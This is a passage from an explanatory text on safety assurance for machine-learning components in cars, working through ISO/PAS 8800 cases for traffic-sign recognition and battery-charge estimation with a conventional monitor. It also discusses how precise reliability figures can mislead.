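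Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through this for a component that recognises traffic signs. The British standards body BSI published the case. It follows the requirements for stop signs in these steps:

1. Vehicle engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. They estimate how many stop signs it will meet, how many images of each it will take, and how far away it must start to brake.
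3. From this they derive a requirement that the component detect stop signs in 95 percent of images in which one stands within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections and errors of position, the latter to 1.2 metres.
4. Developers translate all three into one score that they can measure in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the component finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well its boxes fit the signs.
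5. They require the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and partly hidden signs.
6. They derive requirements for the data, for example that the images must cover every viable combination of these conditions.

Several steps in Hawkins manage uncertainty, although Hawkins writes about functional insufficiencies instead. The stated conditions limit where the claim applies, and the data requirements address gaps in the developers' knowledge. In the developers' tests, the chosen model meets the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins suggests that such findings may lead to a new agreement with the vehicle engineers, such as using the system only up to a certain level of fog.

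Turning the vehicle engineers' allowance into a limit per image can lose information. As with Pai's taxiway signs, a component can meet the limit and still overlook whole signs. If it misses one stop sign in 20 in every image of that sign, a car that passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles misses ten, which may be far more than the engineers allowed in the first step.

The method also needs a lot of data. The six conditions have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 sign classes in every combination would require 74,304 images, and the developers have about 52,000. Some combinations cannot occur, and the developers generate artificial rain, fog and glare to fill gaps, but artificial rain may not affect the component as real rain does.

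ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard and risk analysis outside its scope. Nolte and colleagues note that engineers must have completed the safety analysis of the whole system before they apply the document. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises this starting point, arguing that nobody has yet broken down the acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component in cars that drive themselves while the driver does something else.

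Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, consider a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway. They pair the network with a simple conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous outputs. Developers can then assign strict safety requirements to the monitor, using the established methods of ISO 26262, and follow ISO/PAS 8800 for the network. Safety still depends on the network itself for any failures the monitor cannot catch.

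Because the network in this case acts as a sensor, Skoglund and colleagues start with the failure modes that ISO 26262 lists for ordinary sensors. The output can be out of range, consistently too high or low, stuck at one value, or oscillating. They then ask how poor or outdated training data could contribute to each failure mode.

To test the network, researchers fixed single bits of its input data at 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors in the network's estimates, followed by faults in the current data and then the temperature data. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs but affected the estimates least, so engineers could not have ranked the dangers from the input data alone.

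The voltage result also matters for the monitor, because if the network and the monitor read the same voltage sensor, one fault could cause a wrong estimate and prevent the monitor from noticing it. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the network and the monitor would then be the same mistake as with the camera and the radar. Comparing redundant sensors, one of the measures that Skoglund and colleagues list, would reduce this risk. They have not yet evaluated how well the monitor works.

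### Whether precise figures mislead

In the two-sensor example, the probability of 0.000038 rests on an assumed traffic mix and an untested assumption of independence. A manager who sees only the final figure may take it for a measurement and think that the engineers know far more than they do. Khlaaf rejects treating AI systems like hardware and considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for them. She also warns that misused safety terms can create "a false sense of safety". She prefers methods that start from the hazards of the whole system and a precise description of where people will use it.

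Pan and colleagues' analysis of self-driving tests in California supports this worry. They examined how often cars left automated mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2 percent a month, which looked like weak evidence of progress under the usual statistical assumptions. But the events varied more than those assumptions allow. Correcting for this increased the margin of error by almost half, and they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

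They found the problem by calculating more carefully, though, and dropping the figures would have hidden it. The same applies to the fault tree. The reassuring statement "the car has two different sensors" relies on the same assumption of independence as the figure of 0.000038, even though it contains no numbers. Once engineers put the assumption into a formula, they can see that it may change the result a hundredfold and decide to test it.

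Pan and colleagues accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They regard the evidence as valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. A figure that meets these requirements is harder to misuse. For region A, the engineers could report that both sensors miss between 0.000038 and 0.0038 of pedestrians, a range that allows for independent misses and for an overlap they have not yet measured. Khlaaf also uses broad bands in an example risk assessment, where "occasional" covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.1.

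Her objection remains strong for hazards missing from the model. The fault tree for the two sensors covers only pedestrians, so even very wide intervals in it would not account for a moose.
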